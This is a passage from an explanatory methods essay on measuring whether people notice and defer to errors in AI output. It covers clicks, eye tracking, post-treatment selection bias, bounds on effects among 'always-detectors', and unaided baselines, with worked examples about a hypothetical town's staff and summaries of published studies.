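Many researchers record whether people opened the information that would have exposed an error. In Lyell and colleagues' study, the students could look up any medicine in a standard reference work and were instructed to trust it over the software if the two disagreed. *Reduced verification of medication alerts increases prescribing errors*, published on AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's patient-safety site, summarises a simulation study that recorded whether medical students used such references. The students were less likely to use them when the software was on, even when it was wrong.

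This is good evidence that people check less when they have an aid, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But clicks are an unreliable measure of whether someone noticed an error. A student who remembers that a medicine is dangerous for people with asthma can spot the mistake without looking anything up. Another might open the right page and skim past the warning, just as some people in the life-support simulation opened every reading they needed but could not report what the readings had shown.

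*Check the box!* used a similar approach in a hiring task. Participants chose between job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard, and the researchers scored how intensively participants checked its recommendations. Those who checked more chose more suitable applicants, on average. Telling participants that the system could make errors led them to check more, but reminding them that they were responsible for the decision did not.

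However, the study treats a low checking score as automation bias in itself. Someone who studies every applicant's file and then follows a bad recommendation therefore shows very little automation bias, though *Check the box!* acknowledges that people can do this. Clicks fit D much less well than they fit the definition of overreliance as checking too little. Even under that definition, researchers have to validate clicks before using them as a measure of anything beyond the clicks themselves, as Peh and colleagues say of logged actions in general.

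### Reading time

Students who rejected the false diagnosis in the life-support simulation slowed down, but Beck and colleagues found no sign that their participants did so when they noticed an error. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong value and 55 seconds on tables with a correct one, and they averaged 55 seconds whether or not they judged the value correctly. Yet they caught more than three quarters of the easier errors, so they noticed many errors that did not show up in their reading times.

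This may be because noticing an error can make a check either shorter or longer. A person who finds a wrong digit can stop at once, while someone who finds nothing has to go through the whole table. But a person who is unsure will go back and look again, and these effects can cancel out in an average. Comparing people instead of tables gave a slightly clearer result. After adjustment for age, attitudes to AI and other factors, slower participants caught more errors but also raised more false flags.

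Time spent also depends on the material. In the hiring study, people whose dashboard showed more condensed data spent less time on the screen that displayed it. They may have been less careful, or they may have had less to read.

### Eye tracking

Eye trackers record where people look and for how long, so they can show whether someone looked at an error. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, explain why this is not enough to show that the person noticed it, using a 2007 simulator study of 20 pilots by Sarter and colleagues. In that study, the researchers put the autopilot into a mode in which the aircraft would not begin its descent when it should. Four pilots made sure the right mode was set in time. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the display of the wrong mode and did nothing about it, and many of the pilots whose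 aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

The nine pilots may not have noticed which mode the display showed, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what that mode would do. These problems call for different help, and researchers cannot tell them apart from eye tracking alone, so Sarter and colleagues also asked pilots how each mode worked. The town could similarly ask Ben at the end, among other questions about local history, when the bridge opened. If he doesn't know, he could have looked at 1932 for a long time without recognizing it as an error.

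Eye tracking is better at ruling out detection than at establishing it. People's minds can wander while their eyes stay on the instruments, or they may be looking at one thing while listening to another, so a recorded look doesn't establish that they noticed an error. Someone who never looked at a number is unlikely to have noticed that it was wrong, although pilots pick up some changes from the corner of their eye, without a direct look for the tracker to record.

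Eye-tracking data is more useful when researchers summarise when a person looked at each part of the screen, not just the share of time they spent looking at it. When an autopilot changes mode, for example, it matters much more whether the pilot looked at the mode display after the change. People often can recognise an error in AI output only by comparing two things, so a useful sign would be their eyes moving back and forth between the AI's value and the correct cell of the table. This would be evidence that they compared the two, but not that they noticed the error.

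### Comments and confidence

A spontaneous remark such as "that date's wrong" is about the best evidence that someone noticed an error. Silence is weak evidence that they missed it. Anna might say nothing because she assumes the assistant knows better, and a participant in a writing experiment might think a fault too minor to mention. A bonus for good feedback makes silence less likely, but it also encourages people to find fault with work that has no errors.

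Researchers can ask people to think aloud, as Ghosh and colleagues did in a separate study with 12 participants. This reveals doubts that people would never put in written feedback. It may also make them more careful than usual, so the detection rate may not apply to people who work in silence. Mumaw and Billman suggest making the talking part of the job, for example by having pilots tell each other what they see, which crews do anyway. In Ghosh and colleagues' interviews, each participant also reviewed the same faulty project three times, with a different prompt or none, so they could have found the fault on the third pass only because they had already reviewed the project twice.

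Comments can also show that someone saw a warning but disagreed with it. When the prescribing software correctly warned about a dangerous medicine, students still prescribed it in 8% of cases, and had to give a reason. Some wrote that it was the patient's usual dose, or named the condition it was meant to treat. Lyell and colleagues count these as omission errors, which they define as failures to detect a prescribing error, but the students had just read a warning about it. "Noticing" the error could mean either seeing the warning or accepting that it was right, and D, as defined here, requires acceptance.

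Confidence ratings might reveal vague suspicions that a yes-or-no measure misses. If people are less sure about wrong outputs than about correct ones, some part of the error must have registered with them. But confidence often differs little between the two. The programmers, for example, were about equally confident in their judgements of correct and incorrect assertions. Ghosh and colleagues asked participants to rate how ready each draft was for use before and after the thinking prompt. More people changed their rating on faulty projects than on clean ones, but the difference was not significant. A lower rating also does not show that the person found the fault, because a prompt to look for questionable assumptions could lower anyone's opinion of a draft.

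General questions about trust are even less useful, because they measure what people think of the assistant, not what they noticed in a particular draft. Medical Economics reports that after the patient-message experiment, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed its drafts were safe to use, though all but one of the physicians had sent at least one message containing an error.

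### When to ask

The obvious way to find out whether people noticed an error is to ask them, but the answer depends on when the question comes.

Asking people during the task whether they noticed an error makes them more alert to later ones. Suppose staff normally spot 30% of the wrong facts in notices, but 60% once they have been asked whether a notice contained a mistake. If each person sees one wrong fact before the first question and four after it, they will spot 54% on average, nearly double the rate in ordinary work. Asking about accurate notices too keeps the question from revealing which notices are wrong, but it doesn't stop people from becoming more suspicious in general.

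Mumaw and Billman describe a version for pilots in which the researcher briefly hides the instruments and asks for a current value, such as the airspeed. This measures what pilots are aware of before they have time to forget it. It also gives them a reason to watch the airspeed that is unrelated to flying the aircraft, because they expect to be asked again.

Asking people after the task whether they noticed an error avoids disrupting their work, but it relies on memory. Some people who noticed the error will have forgotten it. Others will wrongly believe they noticed it because of hindsight bias, particularly if the question tells them what the error was. For example, if a researcher asks Ben whether he noticed that 1932 was wrong, he may sincerely recall thinking it looked a bit early, even if he didn't.

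These mistakes can offset each other. Suppose 30 of 100 people noticed an error. If 10 of them forget, and 14 of the 70 who missed it come to believe they saw it, 34 will say they noticed. The estimate of D is nearly right, but 14 of those 34 people never noticed the error, which would distort any analysis of how people behave after noticing.

In the life-support simulation, Manzey and colleagues asked participants about the error straight after the critical decision, when the question could not affect how they handled later errors because there were none. This was a good compromise, but each participant contributed only one answer about one critical error.

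If the town can't use each participant for only one error, it could ask a random half of its staff after every notice and the other half only at the end. If the first half leave fewer errors in their later notices than the second half, the difference shows how much the questions alerted them. For both halves, an open question such as "Was anything in this notice wrong, and if so, what?" is safer than one that names the date. The town should also ask some people about a mistake that was never there, such as a wrong phone number when the number was correct. The share who claim to have noticed it roughly indicates how many of the other claims are reconstructions.

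### Recording noticing, reporting and acting separately

No single measure can stand in for noticing, so it is safest to record three things for every item, including those where the output is correct. *Noticed* means the person realised the output was wrong, judged by their answer to an open question asked before anyone reveals the error. *Reported* means they told someone about the error or flagged it without being asked. *Acted on* means they removed or corrected it in the final version. Each should have its own column and a recorded time, and should be marked "unknown" if the evidence for it is missing, not guessed from the others. Clicks, reading times and eye movements go in separate columns, as evidence of how the person checked.

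Suppose 100 members of staff each review a notice with a wrong date:

| What the person did | Noticed | Reported | Acted on | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never questioned the date and left it in | No | No | No | 50 |
| Replaced the paragraph with text from an old leaflet, which had the right date | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Realised it was wrong, but left it in and said nothing | Yes | No | No | 10 |
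| Told a supervisor, but left it in | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Corrected it without telling anyone | Yes | No | Yes | 10 |
| Told a supervisor and corrected it | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20 |

The wrong date stays in 65 of the notices, so A is 65%. What a researcher concludes about D, u and r depends on which column they use as the measure of noticing:

| Column used | D | u | r | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
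| Noticed | 45% | 91% | 33% | 65% |
| Reported | 25% | 80% | 20% | 65% |
| Acted on | 35% | 100% | 0% | 65% |

All three rows satisfy the formula A = (1 − D)u + Dr, so a researcher who used the wrong column couldn't tell from the arithmetic. The bottom row is the most misleading. If a study counts an error as noticed only when the participant corrects it, it can't record anyone as noticing an error and accepting it, so r will always be zero, however deferential the participants are. The study would count the ten people who behaved like Anna with the 50 who behaved like Ben.

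Even the 33% in the top row includes the five people who told a supervisor and left the date for someone else to fix. They did not defer to the AI in any ordinary sense, and without them the figure would be 10 in 45, or 22%.

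## Analysing only the people who noticed the error

Once researchers have recorded who noticed an error, they can drop everyone else from the analysis. They would drop Ben, who didn't know the date was wrong, and keep Anna, who did. Participants who noticed a given error are called *detectors*, and the share of them who accept it is r, deference after noticing. Errors that people missed can't inflate this figure. This looks like a simple way for the town to find out whether its staff knowingly let more mistakes through when a draft has an AI label.

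But staff notice or miss an error after they have seen the label. If the label changes how carefully they read, dropping those who missed the error removes different kinds of people from the two groups, and random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable. Statisticians call this *post-treatment selection*, choosing whom to analyse based on something the treatment (here, the label) may have affected.

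### How the comparison goes wrong

Suppose the town takes 200 staff and randomly gives half of them a notice labelled as AI-written, and the other half the same notice labelled as a colleague's. Each half, or arm, contains the same mix of people:

| Who they are | People in each arm | Accept the error if they notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice under either label | 40 | 10%, whatever the label |
| Notice only under the human label | 30 | 40% |
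| Never notice | 30 | – |

Everyone who misses the error accepts it. The experiment then gives these results:

| | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 40 | 70 |
| Accepted after noticing | 4 | 16 |
| Accepted without noticing | 60 | 30 |
| Acceptance among detectors | 10% | 23% |
| Acceptance among everyone | 64% | 46% |

If a researcher kept only the detectors, the AI label would appear to make staff 13 percentage points less likely to let a known error through, even though the 40 people who notice the error under either label treat it the same way in both arms. The gap arises because the human label leads 30 more people to notice the error, and these people are more deferential. Their counterparts in the AI arm miss it and are excluded from the analysis. The restriction also hides that staff as a whole accept the wrong notice 18 points more often under the AI label, which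 is the result that matters most to the town.

People who notice an error only when they read closely are plausibly less sure that it is an error, and so more inclined to defer to the AI. If they were less inclined to defer, the bias would be in the opposite direction.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, produced a similar reversal with real data. They described a state judge to about 1,200 people and told a random half that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court pick. Overall, this news lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Among people who saw her politics as close to their own, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. But people rated her politics after half of them had heard the news, which made her seem more conservative. The people who felt close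 to her were therefore more conservative in the group that heard the news than in the group that didn't.

Montgomery and colleagues found that researchers had made this mistake in 35 of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals, by selecting people based on, or adjusting for, something the treatment could have affected. Coppock (2019) discusses an example much like the town's. Researchers e-mailed election officials under Latino or non-Latino white names, then compared the friendliness of the replies. Officials answered 70.5% of the e-mails with white names and 64.8% of those with Latino names, so the officials who replied to one set may have differed from those who replied to the other.

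### People who would notice under either label

To compare the same kind of people across the experiment's conditions, the town needs *always-detectors*, people who would notice the error in every condition. Statisticians define such groups through *potential outcomes*, the results that the same person would produce under each treatment.

Let N(AI) be 1 if a person would notice the error under the AI label and 0 if they would miss it, and define N(human) in the same way. Each person has both values, but the town sees only the one for the label they received. The two values sort people into four *principal strata*: those who would notice under both labels, only the human label, only the AI label, or neither. If Y is 1 when a person accepts the notice and 0 when they don't, the effect that the town wants is

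E[Y(AI) − Y(human) | N(AI) = N(human) = 1]

which is the average difference that the label makes to acceptance among always-detectors.

The label cannot move anyone from one stratum to another, because each stratum is defined by whether a person would notice the error under each label. Ding and Li (2017) explain in *Causal Inference* that researchers can therefore treat a person's stratum like a characteristic fixed before the experiment, such as age. But researchers cannot observe which stratum a person belongs to. Someone in the human arm who noticed the error could be an always-detector or someone who would have missed it under the AI label.

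Ding and Li describe a medical version of the problem, known as truncation by death. If some patients die before a trial measures their quality of life, they have no quality of life to measure. A fair comparison has to focus on patients who would survive under either treatment. Similarly, someone who missed an error never decided how to respond to it. Only always-detectors would face that decision under both labels, so they are the only people for whom we can ask whether the label changes it.

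### Bounds on the effect

The town cannot identify the always-detectors, but it can work out the highest and lowest acceptance rates they could have had. This is easiest if we assume *monotonicity*, which means that nobody would notice the error with the AI label but miss it without it.

Every detector in the AI arm is then an always-detector. Four of these 40 people accepted the error, so the acceptance rate among always-detectors under the AI label is 10%.

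Since the town assigned the labels at random, the human arm should also contain about 40 always-detectors, along with 30 other detectors. Sixteen of these 70 people accepted the error. The acceptance rate among always-detectors under the human label could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if all 16 were among the other 30, to 40% (16 of 40), if all 16 were always-detectors.

Subtracting these figures from 10% puts the effect of the AI label, compared with the human label, between −30 and +10 percentage points. The true effect in the example is zero, but the town couldn't rule out from its data that the AI label makes people much stricter about known errors, or somewhat more lenient. A larger experiment wouldn't narrow this range, because the calculation already treats the percentages as exact. In a real experiment, sampling error would widen it further.

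The range also depends on monotonicity, which could easily be false because an AI label might make some staff suspicious and others complacent. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, give bounds that don't need the assumption. In each arm, the share of detectors who are not always-detectors is at most the share of people who missed the error in the other arm, divided by the share who noticed it in this one. For the human arm, that limit is 0.60/0.70, or 86%, so as few as 10 of the 70 detectors might be always-detectors, and anywhere from none to all of those 10 might have accepted the error. For the AI arm, it is 0.30/0.40, or 75%, so as few as 10 of the 40 detectors might be always-detectors, of whom between zero and four accepted the error. The effect could then be anywhere from −100 to +40 points.

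The bounds are much tighter when nearly everyone notices the error. Suppose 80 people notice it under the AI label and eight of them accept it, while 84 notice it under the human label and 10 accept it. Assuming monotonicity, the effect must lie between −2.5 and +2.5 percentage points. Comparing only the people who noticed is therefore least informative for subtle errors, the kind that make researchers want to separate deference from detection. Researchers could narrow the bounds by using a more obvious error or pointing the error out, but they would then be measuring how people respond to obvious errors.

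A narrower estimate requires stronger assumptions. Ding and Li describe models that treat each person's stratum as missing data and estimate it from their background and behaviour. Some analysts assume that people with the same background would accept noticed errors equally often, whatever their stratum. If the town knew nothing useful about its staff's backgrounds, this assumption would give always-detectors in the human arm the same 23% acceptance rate as all detectors in that arm, and reproduce the mistaken estimate of −13 points.

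All of these calculations also treat the record of who noticed the error as correct, but any measure of noticing will misclassify some people. Tyler (2025), in *Bounding causal effects in survey experiments with noncompliance or inattention*, develops bounds for checks that sometimes misclassify people.

### Equal detection rates are not enough

Aronow and colleagues show that comparing only the people who noticed the error can mislead even when the same share noticed it in both arms. In a version of their example adapted to the town, a third of the staff are always-detectors, who notice the error under both labels, and they never accept it. Another third notice it only under the AI label and would never accept it. The rest notice it only under the human label and always accept it. Two thirds therefore notice the error in each arm, and the label does not affect how always-detectors respond.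 Yet among those who notice, none accept the error in the AI arm and half accept it in the human arm.

Aronow and colleagues replicated a survey experiment on nuclear weapons with about 2,700 participants. Pass rates on a question about the article participants had read were similar in different conditions, but different kinds of people failed. In one condition, 6.4% failed, and about 25% of them were women. In another, 7.5% failed, and about 64% of them were women.

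Comparing detectors' backgrounds across arms can reveal a problem like this. But even if the detectors in the two arms match in age and experience, they may differ in ways nobody measured, such as how willing they are to contradict a colleague.

In the nuclear weapons experiment, dropping people who failed the check also removed part of the effect. Many people read that conventional weapons were moderately less effective than nuclear ones and took this to be a large difference. They failed the check, but their reading of the article plausibly shaped their opinions about a nuclear strike. With these people included, the evidence that Americans would support such a strike was stronger than in the original study.

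### Reporting everyone first

Aronow and colleagues recommend focusing on the *intention-to-treat effect*, the difference between the arms when researchers keep everyone they assigned. For the town, that means reporting that 64% accepted the notice and 40% noticed the error under the AI label, compared with 46% and 70% under the human label. Both comparisons keep the benefit of random assignment because they include everyone. They don't show how the label affects always-detectors, but they show what would happen if the town adopted it.

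Researchers can report detection and later behaviour side by side without excluding anyone. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, did this with experts who reviewed the system's ratings. The experts objected to 44% of the ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong and to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the wrong ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. The study separately reports that experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The experts objected to wrong ratings far more often than to correct ones, which someone who read only the revision figures could miss.

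### Measuring vigilance before the label

Researchers can safely select people by something they measured before assigning the treatment. The town could first give everyone a few unlabelled notices with planted errors and identify the staff who catch most of them. It could then assign the labels at random and compare the arms among these vigilant staff. The comparison would be fair because the label could not have affected who was in the vigilant group.

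However, it would measure something slightly different, the label's total effect on people who are generally good at finding mistakes, including any change in how carefully they read. A vigilant person can still miss a later error, and the label may affect whether they do.

To get closer to r, the town could show staff the actual notice without a label, record whether they noticed the wrong date, then reveal the label and ask whether to send the notice out. Noticing would then come before the treatment, so the town could compare detectors directly. But outside the experiment, staff see the label before they read the notice. And once someone has told a researcher that a date is wrong, they may be embarrassed to approve the notice.

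*Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2024) analyses this trade-off. If researchers measure a characteristic after the treatment, the treatment may have changed it. If they measure it beforehand, the measurement may change how people respond to the treatment (*priming bias*). For example, staff who have just searched for planted errors will probably read the next notice more suspiciously than usual, whatever its label.

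In a third design, the town could randomly assign half its staff to take the vigilance test before they see a labelled notice and half to take it afterwards. This would show whether testing first changes how often people accept the error on average, and whether the label changes average vigilance scores. It would not show how each person would have behaved with the other timing, so it cannot remove both biases by itself.

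Blackwell and colleagues use an experiment in Kenya to show how much uncertainty can remain. Participants heard either a generic campaign speech or one that mentioned land rights, and researchers randomised whether participants were asked about the security of their own land before or after the speech. A conventional analysis suggested that mentioning land rights increased support among people with insecure land by 25 to 50 points more than among others. But without assumptions beyond random assignment, the data could not show whether the effect was larger or smaller for people with insecure land. The bounds on this difference excluded zero only with additional assumptions, such as that asking after the speech could change people's sense of security in only one direction.

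Researchers can relax such assumptions by allowing for some priming, up to a limit. Suppose the town tests vigilance first and finds that the AI label raises acceptance by 12 points among vigilant staff. If testing can push acceptance in only one direction, and changes the decisions of at most 5% of these staff in each arm, the effect without priming is between 7 and 17 points. Blackwell and colleagues cite studies in which priming made little difference in political science experiments. A test that makes people search for errors seems more likely to change their behaviour than a question about their political views, so the town should be cautious about assuming a low limit.

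### Instrumental variables

Psychologists often want to study an internal state that they can't assign directly. Mathur (2025) explains in *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* that they instead assign something meant to produce the state, then check whether it did. Noticing is such a state, and a researcher might treat the label as an *instrument*, a randomly assigned influence on noticing that can be used to estimate the effect of noticing.

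In the town's experiment, the human label raises detection by 30 percentage points and lowers acceptance by 18. If the label lowers acceptance only by helping people notice the error, then noticing reduces acceptance by 18/30, or 60 percentage points, among people who notice the error only with the label. This matches the example, where those 30 people always accept the error when they miss it and accept it 40% of the time when they notice it.

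The calculation relies on the *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that the label affects acceptance only through noticing. This implies that the label does not affect acceptance among always-detectors. Researchers therefore can't use the calculation to test whether the label changes deference after people notice the error, because the assumption already rules that out.

The calculation is also wrong if the assumption is false. If always-detectors accepted 30% of noticed errors under the AI label instead of 10%, acceptance in that arm would rise to 72%. The gap between the arms would be 26 points, and the same method would estimate that noticing reduces acceptance by 87 points instead of 60. Aronow and colleagues warn that researchers can't verify the exclusion restriction from their data and usually can't guarantee it through design.

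### Combining several imperfect checks

In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) try to estimate effects among people who took in a treatment, without assuming that any single check identifies them correctly. They use "engaged" to mean either paying attention or taking in what the treatment was supposed to convey. They aim to estimate the *engaged average treatment effect*, the average effect on people who would be engaged if they received the treatment.

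The method first estimates the share of people who are engaged. Three yes-or-no checks have eight possible patterns of passes and failures. The patterns' shares add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent figures. The seven unknowns are the share of people who are engaged and each check's pass rate among engaged people and among everyone else. If the checks' errors are unrelated, researchers can work out all seven. Two checks would provide only three figures for five unknowns. The full method makes this estimate among people with similar backgrounds and then combines the results.

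The second step divides the effect on everyone by the estimated share of engaged people. This works if the treatment never makes anyone less engaged and has no average effect on people who would not be engaged with or without it.

Nakamura and Imai used a new method to reanalyse two experiments. In one, 376 people read an article about a proposed Ku Klux Klan rally that stressed either public safety or free speech. The safety article reduced support for allowing the rally by 36 points among everyone and by 40 points among those who passed all four attention checks. With the new method, they estimated a reduction of 48 points among attentive people, although the confidence intervals overlapped. In the other experiment, people read tips on spotting false news. Only 65.6% passed all three comprehension checks, but Nakamura and Imai estimated that 83.6% had taken in the tips. Counting only people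 with perfect scores as treated would make the estimated effect on them about 27% larger.

To use the framework for error detection, the town would have to treat the human label as the treatment, because in the example that label never makes people less likely to notice the error. People who would miss the error under either label would also have to accept it equally often under both, which is reasonable if u is close to 1. Under these assumptions, the human label reduces acceptance by an average of 26 points among people who would notice the error under that label (the 18-point effect divided by the 70% who notice under the human label).

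This figure is correct, but it averages the 40 always-detectors, for whom the label makes no difference, with the 30 people for whom it cuts acceptance by 60 points by helping them notice the error. It therefore doesn't measure the effect on always-detectors alone. Nakamura and Imai avoid defining their target as people who would be engaged under every condition, because that group may be tiny or empty when the control condition contains nothing to engage with. In a labelling experiment, though, the error is present in both arms, and researchers can measure a change in r only among the people who notice it in both.

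The framework would also need three measures of noticing whose mistakes were unrelated. Clicks on a source and eye movements between two numbers would not qualify, because someone who compares the numbers without understanding them will produce both. Unprompted flags and corrections also have related mistakes, because someone who notices the error but is reluctant to contradict the AI may do neither. Nakamura and Imai provide a test of whether the measures are related, as they should be if they measure the same thing. But two measures may also agree because they misclassify the same people, and the test cannot distinguish this from agreement because both measured noticing correctly.

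The method's first step may be more useful to the town than its second. Even good measures of noticing misclassify some people, so combining three suitable ones could give a better estimate of D in each arm than any one alone. *Post-treatment problems* (Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre, 2025) studies the same group of people as Nakamura and Imai but allows the treatment to affect those who don't respond to it, so it gives a range instead of a single estimate.

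### What reliance studies do

Reliance experiments that keep only people who noticed the error are hard to find, though several use related restrictions. The closest may be the Berlin experiments, where the researchers excluded anyone who had followed the obviously wrong advice. This rule selected participants by what they did after seeing the adviser's label. It also removed anyone who, like Anna, noticed the error and followed the advice anyway. The rule would therefore be useless for measuring r, although the researchers were studying trust.

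Other researchers look only at cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* does this for its measures of appropriate reliance, one of which covers cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. People answered before they saw the advice, so the advice could not have affected who disagreed, but any treatment given before the first answer could have. Also, someone who guessed the right answer may not realise that the AI is wrong, so not all of these cases are ones where the person noticed the error.

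Many experiments exclude inattentive participants. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether debugging an AI system helps people rely on it appropriately, and kept only participants who passed every attention check, which left 57 to 60 in each condition. Similar group sizes suggest that dropout rates did not differ greatly between conditions, but as Aronow and colleagues showed, they don't guarantee that the groups contain similar people. The restriction is safe if the checks came before the treatment, or if the treatment could not affect who passed.

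An ordinary exclusion rule can remove people who noticed an error. Jones and colleagues had 486 students either discuss questions with a helpful or an unhelpful assistant or only read a hint from it, and excluded 17 of them for consulting outside sources. The rule makes sense for studying persuasion, but a student might well look something up because the assistant's advice seemed wrong. That would happen more often with the unhelpful assistant, so the rule could make it look more persuasive than it was. With only 17 students excluded, the bias is probably small.

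Checks on whether people remember a label raise the same problem. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), people played ten rounds against opponents labelled as human or AI, all of whom were human. The researchers then excluded participants who could not correctly recall the labels. This was not a study of reliance, but reliance researchers could easily adopt the same rule. Some labels are harder to recall than others. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to say who had written the comments they had just rated, and 87.4% of those with the human label and 86.4% of those with the AI label answered correctly. If the five groups were about the same size, the overall figure of 82.2% implies that only about 68% of those with the label "AI with human assistance" answered correctly. Excluding everyone who answered incorrectly would remove about a third of that group but about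 an eighth of the human-label group.

### When keeping only detectors is fine

Analysing only the people who noticed the error causes no bias if the treatment cannot change who notices it. This is true when researchers record noticing before they assign the treatment. It may also be nearly true when the error is so obvious that almost everyone in every arm notices it.

Analysing only the people who noticed the error is also fine when the question is purely descriptive. For example, one in 78 from the life-support simulation is a legitimate estimate of r for those students and that error. Likewise, if the town already labels every draft as AI-written, the AI arm alone shows that 60 of the 64 people who accepted the wrong notice had missed the error. The town would therefore do better to help staff find mistakes than to encourage them to overrule the AI.

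The town could also report that detectors accepted the error 10% of the time under one label and 23% under the other, as long as it didn't conclude that the label changed how readily people deferred. The same caution applies when researchers compare r for subtle and obvious errors. The people who notice a subtle error may be unusually careful or knowledgeable, while almost anyone can notice an obvious one. If r is lower for the subtle error, that may be because the people who caught it were more confident in their own judgement.

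## Adjusting reliance measures for errors that are hard to catch

Researchers can keep everyone in the analysis, including the people who missed the error, and adjust the acceptance rate, A, for how hard the error was to catch. Suppose 73% of the town's staff send out a notice with the wrong date for the bridge. That figure is stronger evidence of overreliance if most of them had just written down the right date themselves than if most would have got it wrong without an AI. It also matters how obscure the date is, and whether the staff who questioned it also question correct dates. Each of these factors leads to a different adjustment.

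### Subtracting the mistakes people make alone

The simplest adjustment uses an *unaided baseline*, which is how well comparable people do on the same items without the AI. Take only the items that the AI gets wrong. If people answer a share A of them wrongly with the AI's help, and a share B wrongly on their own, then

excess error = A − B

If 60% of staff would have written a wrong year themselves, the AI accounts for only 13 of the 73 percentage points.

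*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) took this approach in a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind. Online workers judged whether sentences from Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. One group did its own research online, while nine others also had a version of an AI fact-checker. The versions showed different combinations of search results, quotations from sources, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was low and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

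| Sentences judged correctly | Alone | With search results and quotations | With reasoning and a verdict as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker right | 71.3% | 79.3% | 86% |
| Fact-checker wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% | about 45% |

(The figure of 45% is an estimate from that group's overall accuracy, which was 69.8%.)

People who worked alone misjudged 38.5% of the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, and people who saw only search results and quotations misjudged about 36%. Neither group had seen the fact-checker's verdict, but without a baseline, a researcher could easily mistake these figures for heavy overreliance. Showing people the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised errors from 38.5% to about 55%. That increase of about 16 points is good evidence that people overrelied on the fact-checker.

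Some well-known results lack this kind of baseline. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Sánchez recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) that the first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

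These numbers are alarming, but they compare results under wrong suggestions with results under right ones, without an unaided baseline. Part of the gap may therefore come from how much the right suggestions helped. In the DeepMind study, people who saw the reasoning and verdict did 41 points worse when the fact-checker was wrong than when it was right. About 15 of those points are help from correct verdicts, and about 10 arise because the sentences the fact-checker got wrong were also harder for people working alone. Only the remaining 16 are harm from wrong verdicts. We can't divide up the radiologists' results this way without knowing how they would have rated the same mammograms unaided.

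An eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the prompts. The AI was therefore associated with a 32-percentage-point increase in misses, but the true effect could be quite different because the study had only ten readers and its cases contained unusually many AI errors.

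### When the AI is wrong and people do no better

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, interpret a baseline differently. They drew questions from sources including science exams, long reading passages and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. They focused on 122 questions where the model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Some people answered these alone, and others saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

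| Questions answered correctly | Alone | With two AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of overreliance, because the suggestions helped significantly when the model was right but not when it was wrong (p = 0.213). But A − B is negative here. On the questions that the model got wrong, people made fewer errors with the suggestions (75.4%) than without them (80.7%), and even the unfavourable end of the confidence interval is only 2.2 points more errors. Someone who took every correct suggestion and ignored every wrong one would produce much the same pattern, with a gain when the model was right and no change when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues found that pattern among people who saw only search results and quotations, and describe it as the ideal. (Jain is an author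 of both papers.)

Xu and colleagues also report that people adopted a suggestion in 61% of cases where the model was wrong. Some of these people would probably have given the same wrong answer without the suggestion, as people did in the DeepMind study. Of the adopted suggestions, 22% were correct, apparently because the researchers classified the model as wrong based on its most frequent answer over 20 attempts rather than the two suggestions people saw. Adopted suggestions that were correct therefore made up about 13% of all answers in these cases (22% of 61%), which is more than enough to account for the 5.3-point gain.

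An A − B near zero means only that the AI did no net harm. Some people may still have overrelied, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. Xu and colleagues describe questions, such as some about the humour in cartoon captions, that most people got right alone and most got wrong with the AI's suggestions. The baseline was also not entirely free of AI, since people who worked "alone" could use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

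A baseline can also shift with pay and practice. In the DeepMind study, a bonus for accuracy raised unaided performance on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. Using the bonus group as the baseline would have added almost six points to the measured overreliance of every group that was not offered a bonus. With practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then, the quotations no longer helped, and the most complete version of the fact-checker made people less accurate. Researchers therefore need to run the unaided group at the same time as the aided ones, with equally experienced people on the same pay.

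When an error is hard to catch, many people get the item wrong even without the AI, so having the AI can raise the error rate only a little. If 90% of people get an item wrong alone (B), the error rate with the AI (A) can be at most 10 points higher, even if everyone defers to the AI completely. Dividing A − B by 1 − B adjusts for this limit. The result, (A − B)/(1 − B), is the net share of correct answers that people lost by having the AI. For the version with reasoning and a verdict, it is about 27%.

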